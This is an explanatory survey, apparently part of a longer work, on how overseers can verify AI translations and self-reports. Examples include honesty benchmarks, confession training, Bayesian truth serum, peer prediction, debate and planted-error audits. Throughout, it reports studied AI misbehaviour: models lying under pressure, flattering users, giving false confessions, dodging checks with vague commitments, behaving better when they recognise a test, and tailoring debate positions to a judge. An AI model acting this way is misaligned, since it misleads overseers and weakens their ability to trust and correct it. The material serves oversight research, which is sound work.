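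Another test is to ask the model what a translation is for before it writes one. If asked afterwards, the model can invent a purpose to suit the result. For example, if its lines don't fit the tune, it can claim they were meant to be read in a concert programme. When the model states the purpose first, the overseer can check the translation against it.

A model can get around this by naming a purpose so vague that any verse would serve it, such as "for readers and singers alike". The overseer can then ask for a more specific commitment, such as whether the model would drop the rhyme or the curls first. Asking may also change the translation, because a model that has just written "for a choir" will probably give more weight to the tune. The overseer can check for this by sending the same request without the question and comparing the translations.

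The overseer can also test a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. Suppose the model says it left the curls out of its translation of a poem to keep the rhyme. The overseer requests 50 translations that must rhyme and 50 that needn't. If the curls appear in 5 of the rhyming translations and 35 of the others, the explanation is plausible. If they appear in 5 of the rhyming translations and 6 of the others, rhyme probably wasn't the main reason.

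However, a model can have two reasons for a choice, either of which would be enough on its own. If the curls fit neither the rhyme nor the syllable count, removing only the rhyme requirement will not change the model's choice, even though the rhyme was a real obstacle. The overseer would need to remove each requirement separately and then both together.

Reading the model's written reasoning is quicker but less reliable. Mytsyk and colleagues found cases where a model reached one conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the opposite as its final answer.

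### Separating lies from mistakes

A false claim in a note could be a lie or a mistake. To tell them apart, an overseer needs evidence of what the model believed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. This avoids the question of whether models believe things in the way people do. Their test has three steps:

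1. Ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, to establish its belief.
2. In a separate prompt, give the model a reason to state something false about that fact.
3. Have an AI judge work out which answer each response commits the model to, and compare the answers with a program.

The researchers count a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and an inaccuracy when its belief contradicts the facts. A model can therefore state a false belief honestly or lie despite knowing the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure the benchmark uses. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another tests whether it will defend a false statement it made earlier.

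Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among ten models whose results they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers also don't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model can improve its honesty score by avoiding the question. When people checked 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4% of the time.

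The benchmark excludes subjective or widely debated questions, and it doesn't measure lies of omission. An overseer can't use it to decide whether a model is honest in calling a verse beautiful, but can use the same method to test the model's note about its translation. The overseer first asks the model several times, in neutral terms, whether the English verse mentions the child's hair. If the model consistently answers no, the overseer tells it that the client will pay only for a complete translation and asks it to write the note. If the model then writes that the translation keeps every image, it has contradicted its own belief.

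### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to admit what they did wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by OpenAI in which a model writes a confession after its main answer. OpenAI rewarded the honesty of the confession separately from the quality of the answer, so a translation model trained this way could admit that it never checked the melody without losing any reward for the verse. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and those models also became more willing to admit hidden goals.

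OpenAI trained the same network to do the task and to confess, so training it to confess could in theory make it worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* proposes putting the honest "personality" in a small add-on instead. The add-on is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the add-on can't change that answer.

Confessions can be false too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports attempts to get confessions about hidden quirks implanted in 14 models. The confession rate varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no implanted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and its details largely followed from the researchers' question.

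An overseer should therefore also ask for confessions about work known to be sound. If a model confesses to dropping an image in 90 of 100 cases where it dropped one, and in 80 of 100 where it didn't, its confession provides almost no evidence that it dropped one.

All these tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" in their prompts, because unrealistic details can make a prompt look like a test. An overseer should likewise write requests that resemble those of real clients.

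In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes oversight as covering audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after incidents. Claim audits suit monitoring well because an overseer can check notes that a model has already sent to real clients. The requests behind those notes contain no artificial pressure or trick question that the model could recognise as a test.

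### The Bayesian truth serum

An overseer also needs honest opinions about the verse itself, from human experts or AI judges. The question "Would you accept this verse for a choir?" has no answer key, and a rater might give whatever answer seems popular or takes the least effort. *Peer prediction* methods address this by scoring each rater's answer against other raters' answers.

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed one of the best-known methods, the *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. Each rater answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Raters do well if they choose an answer that is more common than the group predicted. Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues give the score of a rater who chooses answer *k* as

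score = ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + the sum over all answers *j* of *x̄ⱼ* × ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of the group that chose answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. For *n* raters, this is the *n*th root of the product of their predictions. The rater's own prediction for answer *j* is *yⱼ*. The first part of the formula is the *information score*, and the second is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

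Suppose 40% of a group of translators endorse a singable version of a verse, but everyone had predicted 25%. The information score for endorsing it is ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The other 60% chose an answer that everyone had expected 75% to choose, so their information score is ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Everyone made the same prediction, so everyone's prediction score is

0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60) ≈ −0.05

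The total is about 0.42 for the endorsers and −0.28 for the others.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. Suppose translators think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of their profession would accept a verse. A translator who accepts it can treat that opinion as evidence for the higher figure, and should expect 34% to accept. A translator who rejects it should expect 22%. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, these are the information scores each can expect:

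| | Answers "accept" | Answers "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Translator who would accept the verse | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Translator who would reject the verse | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both translators expect a higher score if they answer honestly. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate it.

The result holds only if raters start with the same background beliefs, form their opinions independently and update their expectations sensibly. It also requires a very large group in which the other raters answer honestly. Even the assumption of shared background beliefs is doubtful, because translators who work with choirs may have quite different beliefs about their profession from those who edit poetry anthologies.

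A high score also doesn't mean that an opinion is right. The 40% scored well because their view was more common than the group had predicted, and the 60% scored badly even if all of them were sincere. When a question has a true answer, the scores can help identify the best-informed people. Cvitanic and colleagues note that in an infinitely large group, the scores rank people by how much probability their information gives to the true answer, though this fails in finite groups. Translators who legitimately disagree about a verse can't be ranked this way, because there is no true answer.

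The prediction score can still help test a model. An overseer can ask the model what share of choral translators would accept its verse, then ask a panel of them whether they accept it. If 60% do, a model that predicted 60% scores 0, and one that predicted 95% scores about −0.56. The overseer learns how well the model predicts disagreement about its work, without having to decide which translators are right.

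### Colluding raters and copies of one model

Raters who collude can earn the scores meant for honest raters. Suppose 25 of 100 translators sincerely endorse a version, as everyone predicted. If another 15 secretly agree to endorse it too, the total rises to 40, and all 40 receive an information score of 0.47. They would receive the same score if all 40 were sincere and the group had underestimated the version's support.

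Copies of one AI model cause a different problem because they aren't independent experts. If a model wrongly believes that *lockig* means "straight", its copies will probably make the same mistake. When every copy gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, the information score is ln(1/1), or 0, whether or not the answer is right. If the copies give different answers, their scores reflect what the model tends to believe, not what translators believe.

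That is less of a problem if the aim is only to make a model report its own belief. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum this way to train SmolLM3-3B against sycophancy. For each question, the model produced 64 responses to a prompt that included a user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, and the truth-serum score was the reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model no correct answers during training.

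| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed under user pressure | 23% | 4% |
| Correct answers under user pressure | 80% | 93% |

The method did about as well as two established methods that train on correct answers, though it needed much more computing power. The researchers acknowledge that it has weaknesses. For example, if every response gives the opposite of what the model believes, the scores are the same as for honest reporting. To avoid this, they rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

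Early in training, flattering answers can score higher than honest ones because the model hasn't yet learned to predict how common flattery is. Without the prediction score, the benefit disappeared and the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. Every response then scored zero, so further training could not correct the problem.

The researchers could tell that accuracy had improved because the true-or-false questions had known answers. On a contested verse, the same training might make a model's opinion more stable under pressure, but the researchers couldn't tell from that whether the opinion was a good one.

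### Peer prediction on longer answers

The truth serum needs a fixed set of answers, but translators and models often write long explanations. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score such texts by how well one helps to predict another. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is. It then reads participant A's answer and estimates again. Participant A's score is

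ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, A scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. An honest and informative answer should help the expert predict what other informed participants wrote, while a misleading one should help less or even make the prediction worse.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it was helping to train.

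A weak expert can be an advantage. It has to rely on A's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than those of an expert that could solve the problem alone. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but an overseer of literary translation would have few such questions.

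The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. The researchers compared models' average scores in each subject with their actual accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Scores in the humanities were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.02), even though these questions had answer keys. The method was also generally worse at detecting deception outside science and mathematics. The researchers suspect this is because people and models start from more varied beliefs in those other subjects. Literary translation is likely to be at least as difficult. Each of two literal versions of a verse can help predict the other because they use the same obvious words, while an inventive version may score badly because nobody else thought of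 it.

Collusion is also a problem here. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

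In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask an AI judge whether two texts come from the same source, a simpler question than which one is better. Their method estimates *mutual information*, or how much one text reveals about another. In theory, someone who distorts a translation without knowing what other translators wrote can only reduce the information it shares with theirs.

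The judge sees some pairs of texts from the same source and some from different sources. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs rejected − 1

If the judge recognises 80% of the matching pairs and rejects 90% of the others, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A judge that guesses at random scores about 0.

The researchers instructed AI models to complete tasks faithfully, in an unusual style, lazily or manipulatively. They then measured how well each method separated the faithful and stylised texts from the lazy and manipulative ones. The table gives the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by how much scores typically vary (Cohen's *d*). A negative number means the lazy and manipulative texts scored higher. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every case.

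| | News translation | Book translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Same source?" | 3.32 | 3.08 |
| "Which is better?", with a reference text | 2.53 | 3.50 |
| "Which is better?", without a reference text | 0.24 | −0.62 |

Without a reference, the judge ranked book translations in reverse order, although the same model did well when asked about sources. The reversal may be specific to GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers repeated the test on 30 book passages with Llama-3.3-70B, the judge scored 0.41 without a reference, and with one it did better than the same-source method.

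*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) also uses mutual information to compare a model's judgments, such as reviews of scientific papers, with reference judgments that needn't be correct. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that AI judges matched human ratings better than other conventional measures did, but were easy to manipulate. Manipulating texts significantly raised their scores from GPT-5-mini in 19 tests, but did not significantly raise their scores on two measures based on mutual information.

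These measures are better at exposing lazy or invented translations than at choosing between good ones. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a writer could raise a score by packing in details from the source, useful or not. The score would probably also favour a literal translation of "Silent Night" over a singable one, even if the translation was for a choir.

An overseer may do best to start with a simple method. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

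### The shuffle test

Sometimes an overseer can't understand the source at all. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) considers the extreme case of a program that is supposed to translate whale sounds into English. Nobody can check its output against the original, and a fluent translation could be entirely made up.

The test uses the order of the conversation. The program translates each turn separately, without seeing the others. A judge then sees the translated turns in their real order and in a shuffled order, and chooses the one that makes more sense. For example, if a young whale asks to dive and its mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the exchange makes less sense with the turns swapped. The program's score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the real order. If the program had invented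 each turn independently, the real order would make no more sense than any other, so the score would be about 0.5.

The researchers tried this on human languages, where they could check the results. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text. GPT-5 judged ten shuffled versions of each translation and saw each pair twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. The researchers compared the scores with ratings by GPT-4, which could see the English version of each article. They then repeated the experiment with ten artificial languages designed to be very unlike human ones.

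| Correlation with the ratings | Wikipedia articles | Artificial languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of each translating model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average score of each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia translations, the correlation was only 0.54. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators over many texts than at judging one translation.

A good translator can fail the test when the order of the original doesn't matter. If cows mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translation will make as much sense in any order. The verses of many songs are also interchangeable, so a low score for a song translation may not be evidence of a bad translator.

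A bad translator can also pass. If each segment begins with a number, a program that translates only the numbers could get a perfect score, although anyone reading the output would notice. A fluent and consistent fabrication would be harder to spot. A program with access to the whole conversation, or to earlier turns, can produce a fictional story in which every turn follows from the last. Even a program that translates each turn separately could make the same errors every time. If it always translated the whales' word for "dive" as "hunt", the mother's reply would still make sense after the young whale's request.

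A model could pass the test on a famous song by recalling a published translation instead of translating the text it was given. The overseer would do better to use an obscure or newly written song whose verses tell a story. Even then, the test could only help to show that the model had followed the original. A literal translation and a singable one would both make more sense with the verses in the right order, so both could pass.

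## Do debate and other scalable oversight methods help?

Scalable oversight methods can help an overseer check a claim about a translation, such as whether a line fits the melody. They can't settle which of two acceptable translations is better, because they assume that every question has one right answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating people's true preferences as a function that gives an answer to each question. The function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI.

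These methods are also still experimental. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the best-known method:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
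2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system said the most useful true things.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answers. They hope each system will have learned to answer honestly because an opponent would have exposed a lie.

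Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million, and the judge can't count them all. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

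Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but 74.4% if the liar could win by getting the program to pick any wrong digit.

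### Debating two acceptable translations

John Freeman Young translated the fourth line of "Silent Night" as "Holy Infant, so tender and mild". Another translator might keep the curls from Joseph Mohr's German lyrics and write "Lovely boy with the curls in his hair". Both lines have nine syllables, with the stresses in the same places. An overseer could ask two models to debate which line is better for a choir.

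The model defending Young's line argues that people sing the carol as a prayer, and that a child's hair is a distraction. Its opponent argues that Mohr wrote about the curls, so a translator should keep them if they fit. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither model can expose a lie. The argument about primes narrows to a fact that the judge can check, but this one narrows to whether tone matters more than imagery. A judge who picks Young's line has put tone first, perhaps without noticing, but the record of the debate will show only that Young's defender won.

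The judge may also just reward the better debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, each pair argued both sides of every question. GPT-o3 still had a win rate above 0.7, where 0.5 would mean it was no more persuasive than its opponents. When the models took turns, the judge usually favoured whichever spoke second.

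The judge's leanings seemed to matter even more. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. When the researchers told the debaters what kind of person the judge was, the debaters often chose to defend the side that such a person would like. If an overseer mentions that they love old hymns, both models could therefore choose to praise Young.

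Irving and colleagues' original rules allow a better answer because the debaters can choose their own positions. One could say that both lines are acceptable and that the choice depends on the client's priorities. In their example about choosing a holiday, a debater can argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. The opponent can win by finding an advantage of one place that nothing about the other offsets. But if judges accept "it depends" too easily, models will learn to give that answer even to questions with a clear answer, such as whether *lockig* means "curly". Many later experiments assign the debaters opposite sides, so neither can answer this way.

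### Debating narrower questions

An overseer can avoid much of this problem by replacing "Which is better?" with questions that have answers.

| Question | "Holy Infant, so tender and mild" | "Lovely boy with the curls in his hair" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the line fit the melody? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it keep the curls? | No | Yes |
| Does it rhyme with Young's third line, which ends in "Child"? | Yes | No |
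| Does it meet the brief "use the words our congregation knows"? | Yes | No |
| Does it meet the brief "keep every image that fits the tune"? | No | Yes |

Suppose the models debate whether the line about the curls fits the melody. One claims it doesn't, because an unimportant word falls on a strong beat. The other asks which word. The strong beats fall on the first, third, sixth and ninth syllables, which are "Love", "boy", "curls" and "hair". The first model has to name one of these or give up, and the judge can sing the line to check. This makes lying harder than exposing the lie, which debate requires.

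The debate about rhyme is useful in a different way. The critic correctly says that "hair" doesn't rhyme with "Child". The defender replies that the third line could end in "pair", which is also closer to the German. The judge learns that choosing the curls means rewriting another line, which an editor would want to know before deciding.

Some narrow questions are harder. The models could also debate whether "tender and mild" is a fair translation of *holder*, which means something like "lovely" or "gracious". A dictionary rules out some answers, but careful translators could still disagree.

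The overseer should choose the questions before the models start arguing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method in which a person questions one model and accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks. Each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 5% and one of the checks covers a false claim in a translation's note, the translation has at most a 5% chance of passing every check. The limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks.

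Even perfect answers to all five questions in the table wouldn't determine which line is better, because the two briefs favour different lines. The client or editor has to choose the brief, just as a purpose-conditional criterion applies only once someone has stated the purpose. The choice of questions can also bias the result. For instance, leaving out rhyme would hide the main practical drawback of keeping the curls. Separate questions about each line can also miss qualities of the whole song, such as a consistent tone.

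Newer forms of debate don't remove this limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) acknowledges that large projects involve "many individual decisions with multiple plausible choices". Its guarantees cover only "sufficiently stable" problems, which roughly means a slight change in the judgments about the parts doesn't reverse the overall answer. A ranking of translations can easily be unstable in a similar way. For instance, the literal translation of "Silent Night" ranks above Young's version once sense gets enough weight.

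### Debate with judges who start out wrong

Researchers need questions with an answer key to find out whether debate leads judges to the truth. All the accuracy results in the rest of this section come from such questions. They show how well people and AI judges handle contested questions, but not how they handle questions with several right answers.

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might reject a true argument because it conflicts with their beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge marked a claim true or false, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or heard a single copy argue for one side, which was the wrong side about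 half the time. Judges could ask questions in both set-ups before giving a final answer. Each set-up had 448 sessions.

| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over the single adviser was clear for judges with mainstream views, but could be due to chance for the sceptics. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were still right.

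However, real advisers aren't deliberately wrong half the time, so this comparison favors debate. The debaters also had reliable sources to cite, whereas nobody can cite a scientific paper to show that tone matters more than curls.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the group behind the experiment on moral dilemmas, tested human judges on factual questions about ten scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know well. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while judges who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate improved accuracy, but only to 7.6 percentage points above the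 50% expected from random guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges did less well. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. This is another reason to keep each judge's separate verdict on a disputed translation.

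Oversight may also get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but all four became less successful as the system grew stronger.

### Asking models to resolve their disagreement

Debaters try to win, so they have no reason to admit an opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets them change their minds. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge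 reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

The researchers used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. They tried two pairs of models and two weak judges.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

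On each question, one of the two models was right, so a judge could have scored 50% by picking between them at random. Debate did no better. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new method, although a judge wouldn't normally know which model was better. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with the new method.

The judge also had little influence. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 joint answers the researchers counted. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never caught it.

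The models would probably also agree on one of the two versions of the carol, a judge would accept it, and the overseer would never learn that there had been a choice. But finding the crux would still be useful if the models stopped there instead of going on to agree on a version. If the crux is whether "hair" rhymes with "Child", the overseer can check it. If it is whether the congregation already knows Young's words, the overseer can ask the client. If it is whether tone matters more than imagery, the editor has to decide.

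### When people trust the AI too much

Editors who know that a model is usually good may not judge its translation with an open mind. They may show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with people who knew that an AI system was usually, but not always, right. The system was right on 75% of the questions.

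In the first study, 192 people answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, talked to the AI system and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before using the AI | 55% |
| People after talking to the AI | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
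| The AI alone | 75% |

People would have done slightly better by copying the AI. Reading both arguments made no reliable difference overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. Those who had it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

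One question in that study asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, one meaning "weep" and the other "scream". The question has a correct answer because the meanings of those words can be looked up in a dictionary. If both options had been good ways of expressing grief, the researchers would have had no correct answer to use.

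An editor can reduce this bias by writing down the translation's purpose and priorities before seeing any version, and by comparing versions without knowing which one the model recommends. Reading arguments for both versions may also help, although Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments only on questions with one right answer.

### Specialists who can only say what is wrong

Another approach is to ask experts for less. In Yin and colleagues' method, a randomly chosen specialist only confirms or rules out the option in their own field. The researchers call a ruled-out option a *complementary label*.

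Suppose there are five options and the system being tested has accuracy *A*. When it is right, it always avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of four wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the four, so the system avoids the ruled-out option three times in four. The share of questions on which it avoids that option is therefore

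*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × 3/4

Solving this for *A*, with *K* options instead of five, gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If the system avoids the ruled-out option on 180 of 200 questions, *q* is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. To match the precision of ordinary answer keys, an overseer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions. Here that is six times as many, so the 200 complementary labels give about the same precision as 33 known right answers.

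The formula goes wrong when several options are acceptable. If *m* options are acceptable and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the others, the same reasoning gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − *m*)(1 − *q*)

| Acceptable options out of five | Estimated accuracy when *q* is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |

The original formula would underestimate a system that often gives acceptable answers. But to use the corrected formula, an overseer has to know how many options are acceptable, which is much of the information the missing answer key would have provided. Translators also don't choose from a fixed list of options. And specialists may rule out different versions for different purposes. A choir director could reject the literal translation of "Silent Night" while the editor of a poetry anthology rejects Young's, which would leave no acceptable version.

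The division of labour is still useful if each specialist looks for a different kind of error. A singer could check whether the words fit the tune, a German speaker whether they contradict the source, and an English editor whether the grammar is sound. Suppose each of 90 translations goes to one of the three at random, and they reject eight in total. If all three had checked every translation, they would probably have found about 24 failures. One translation can fail more than one check, so fewer than 24 translations may be faulty. The checks also don't show which of the remaining translations is best.

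### Measuring success without an answer key

An overseer also needs to know whether a method such as debate makes judges better or just more certain. One test is to compare the judges' verdicts with the spread of verdicts from a panel of experts. Suppose three versions of a translated line are assessed by translators who know that a choir will sing the text, and by two groups of non-expert judges, one with a debate and one without.

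| | Experts who accept it | Judges who accept it, no debate | Judges who accept it, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Version B | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Version C | 10% | 20% | 0% |

Debate raises the share of judges who agree with the expert majority from 73% to 97%, which looks excellent if the overseer treats the majority as the right answer. But it also widens the average gap between the judges' acceptance rate and the experts' from about 7 percentage points to 17. Debate has led the judges to treat version B as almost settled, when four in ten experts would reject it.

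This test needs a fairly large panel. If 60% of all translators would accept version B, a panel of ten could easily split five to five or seven to three. The overseer still has to check the experts' factual reasons. The overseer can also use cultural consensus theory to see whether the panel has one standard or several and, if it has several, should compare a separate spread for each standard. An overseer who wants a model to predict the spread can score its predictions with the prediction part of the Bayesian truth serum.

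Planting errors gives the overseer a partial answer key. The overseer takes good translations, alters some of them in ways that would be wrong whatever the translation is for, and counts how many of the changes the judges catch. For example, the overseer could make the child's curly hair straight, delete a line, or add a false claim to the translator's note. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI research, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight would catch the sabotage.

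It's just as important to count false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 verses contain a planted error.

| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Unchanged verses flagged | 3 of 60 (5%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

Debate helped the judges catch eight more errors, but they also flagged 18 more unchanged verses, so they may have become more suspicious rather than more discerning. An expert should check the flagged verses before counting them all as false alarms, because some could contain real errors nobody had noticed.

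The overseer can also plant changes that are legitimate for the stated purpose, such as replacing the curls with "tender and mild" for a choir that has no preference about imagery. Judges should notice these changes but not call them errors. If they reject the missing curls as often as straight hair, the method isn't separating taste from mistakes.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If judges catch 85% of the planted errors and also find 17 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, so about three remain. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Judges are more likely to miss a subtle misreading that makes good sense in English than an obvious planted error, so many more could remain.

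To see whether rhetoric is deciding the debates, the overseer can have the two models swap sides. If the same model keeps winning whichever line it defends, the judge is rewarding its debating skill. If the same line keeps winning, the overseer can test whether the judge is following the brief by changing it from "use the words our congregation knows" to "keep every image that fits the tune". A judge who is following it should then switch from Young's line to the line that mentions the curls.
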